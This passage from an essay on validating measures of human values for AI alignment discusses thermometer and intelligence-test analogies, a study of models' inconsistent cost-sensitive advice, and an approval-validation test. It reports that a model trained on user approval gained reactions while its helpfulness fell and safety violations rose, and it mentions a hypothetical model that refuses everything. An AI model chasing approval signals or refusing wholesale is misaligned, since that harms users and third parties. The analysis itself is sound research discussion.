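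Without an agreed definition, evidence convinces only people who share a theory of what is being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assaults and another who includes repressed hostility. The same results may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Likewise, proof that a score tracks what people choose will satisfy someone who thinks choices reveal values, but not someone who thinks people often choose badly. Jacobs and Wallach found the same problem in disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness. They argue that these disputes are really about values, and that people should hold them openly so that those affected can take part.

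The dilemma's weak point is the word "certify". Jacobs and Wallach describe construct validity as a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct. The dilemma rules out a certificate that everyone must accept, but a developer could still have good evidence for a score if people can recognise good evidence before they have a full definition.

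### Whether values are like temperature

According to Cronbach and Meehl, the measurement of temperature began with the feeling that some things are hotter than others. The height of a mercury column roughly agreed with that feeling, and different observers read the column alike. The thermometer also revealed regularities that people had missed by touch, such as the constant melting point of a substance. Physicists later explained the readings by the motion of molecules. By then the thermometer had replaced touch as the standard for temperature, although people had first accepted it because it agreed with touch. Intelligence testing began in a similar way. Alfred Binet's test won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and psychologists later trusted the test over the teachers.

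The comparison works fairly well for the values people actually hold, which are facts about their psychology. Researchers might first use people's delayed judgments to check their approval, then find that delayed judgments better predict which advice people stand by for years, and finally use them instead of approval. A measure of what people would value after reflection could improve the same way, but more slowly, because researchers can observe only some of that reflection.

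It works much less well for what is right or worth protecting. Scientists came to trust the thermometer because it made the laws of nature simpler, but no comparable law would show that 1,000 citizens had endorsed an injustice. If a score perfectly predicted what 99% of a country would approve of, including insults to a small minority, its accuracy would not justify the insults. Intelligence testing is also a less reassuring precedent than temperature, because people still dispute what the tests measure even though the tests have long been good at predicting school results.

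### Detecting clear violations

A developer may be able to tell that a model has gone wrong without a full account of human values. Bean and colleagues suggest that when researchers can't agree on what something is, they can at least state what it isn't. Falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution is wrong on almost any account of human values.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tests language models' advice using a survey in which economists asked American households whether they would vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at a given yearly tax. Nobody knows the correct value of cleaner water to a household, but any sensible adviser should recommend the policy less often as the tax rises. Six models advised an imaginary family of four with an income of $75,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, even when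 the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. At that tax, GPT-4o mini still recommended a yes vote 87% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra fell to 0% and 8% respectively.

The flat results might come from a tendency to answer yes, since the researchers didn't vary the order of the options, but they would still be an error. In an earlier round, Haiku had set the maximum a richer household should pay at between $575 and $1,650, depending on the policy.

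The two newest models passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score, yet their valuations averaged about four and six times those of real households. Alexander and Kling conclude, "Consistency is not accuracy." Similarly, a model could avoid every clear moral violation by refusing all requests, but it would be useless. Counting violations also leaves out the questions on which people disagree, where the dilemma is hardest.

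Sample size is another limit. If a developer tests 1,000 conversations and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 violations per million conversations, even if the test prompts are typical of real use. Within these limits, this reply still lets a developer show that a model is misaligned in some respect, or that one version commits fewer clear wrongs than another, without settling what human values are.

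### A test for approval

User approval could be tested in the same way as any other candidate measure. Suppose a company asks a random sample of users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down straight after a response, and nearly all of them reply. Annotators score each response for helpfulness, and a panel scores how safe it is for people other than the user. A month later, the users judge the response again, knowing what came of it. The company also records how friendly the tone was, to check that approval doesn't just measure friendliness. The correlations below are invented to show two patterns the company might find.

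| Correlation of approval with | If approval measures values | If approval measures enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed judgment | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Safety for other people | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Friendly tone | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The 0.6 for delayed judgment is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who rates generously today will probably do so next month. It is also unclear whether asking later is a second way to measure the same thing or whether what people want later is something different. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, an update of Campbell and Fiske's approach, lists this kind of ambiguity between traits and methods among the problems that have held back modern statistical versions of the approach. Agreement with the helpfulness and safety scores is stronger evidence because other people supply them.

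Safety is the most demanding row. Most conversations involve no conflict between the user and anyone else, so a correlation across all of them could be high even if approval were a poor measure of safety in the few that do. The company should therefore calculate the correlation separately for requests that could harm someone. To pass, approval would have to be low even when the harmful answer worked, so the man who wanted to read his partner's messages would have to mark down instructions that let him do it. If approval passed on delayed judgment and helpfulness but failed on safety, the company could reasonably call it a measure of the user's own good in ordinary tasks.

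Even the first pattern would persuade only people who accept that helpfulness, safety and considered judgment are signs of human values. It would also describe approval only as it was before anyone trained a model to raise it. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a check for this second problem, using the example of coaching pupils for a test. If coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test measures something real. If only the scores rise, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual ability.

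Han's experiment at Meta, which trained a model on user approval, comes close to this check. The version trained hardest to receive heart reactions got more of them, but its helpfulness fell and its safety violations rose, so hearts failed the test. Han's team didn't ask users for a later judgment. Another company's measure of approval would pass if the company did ask, and found that approval and later judgments rose together while helpfulness and safety held steady.
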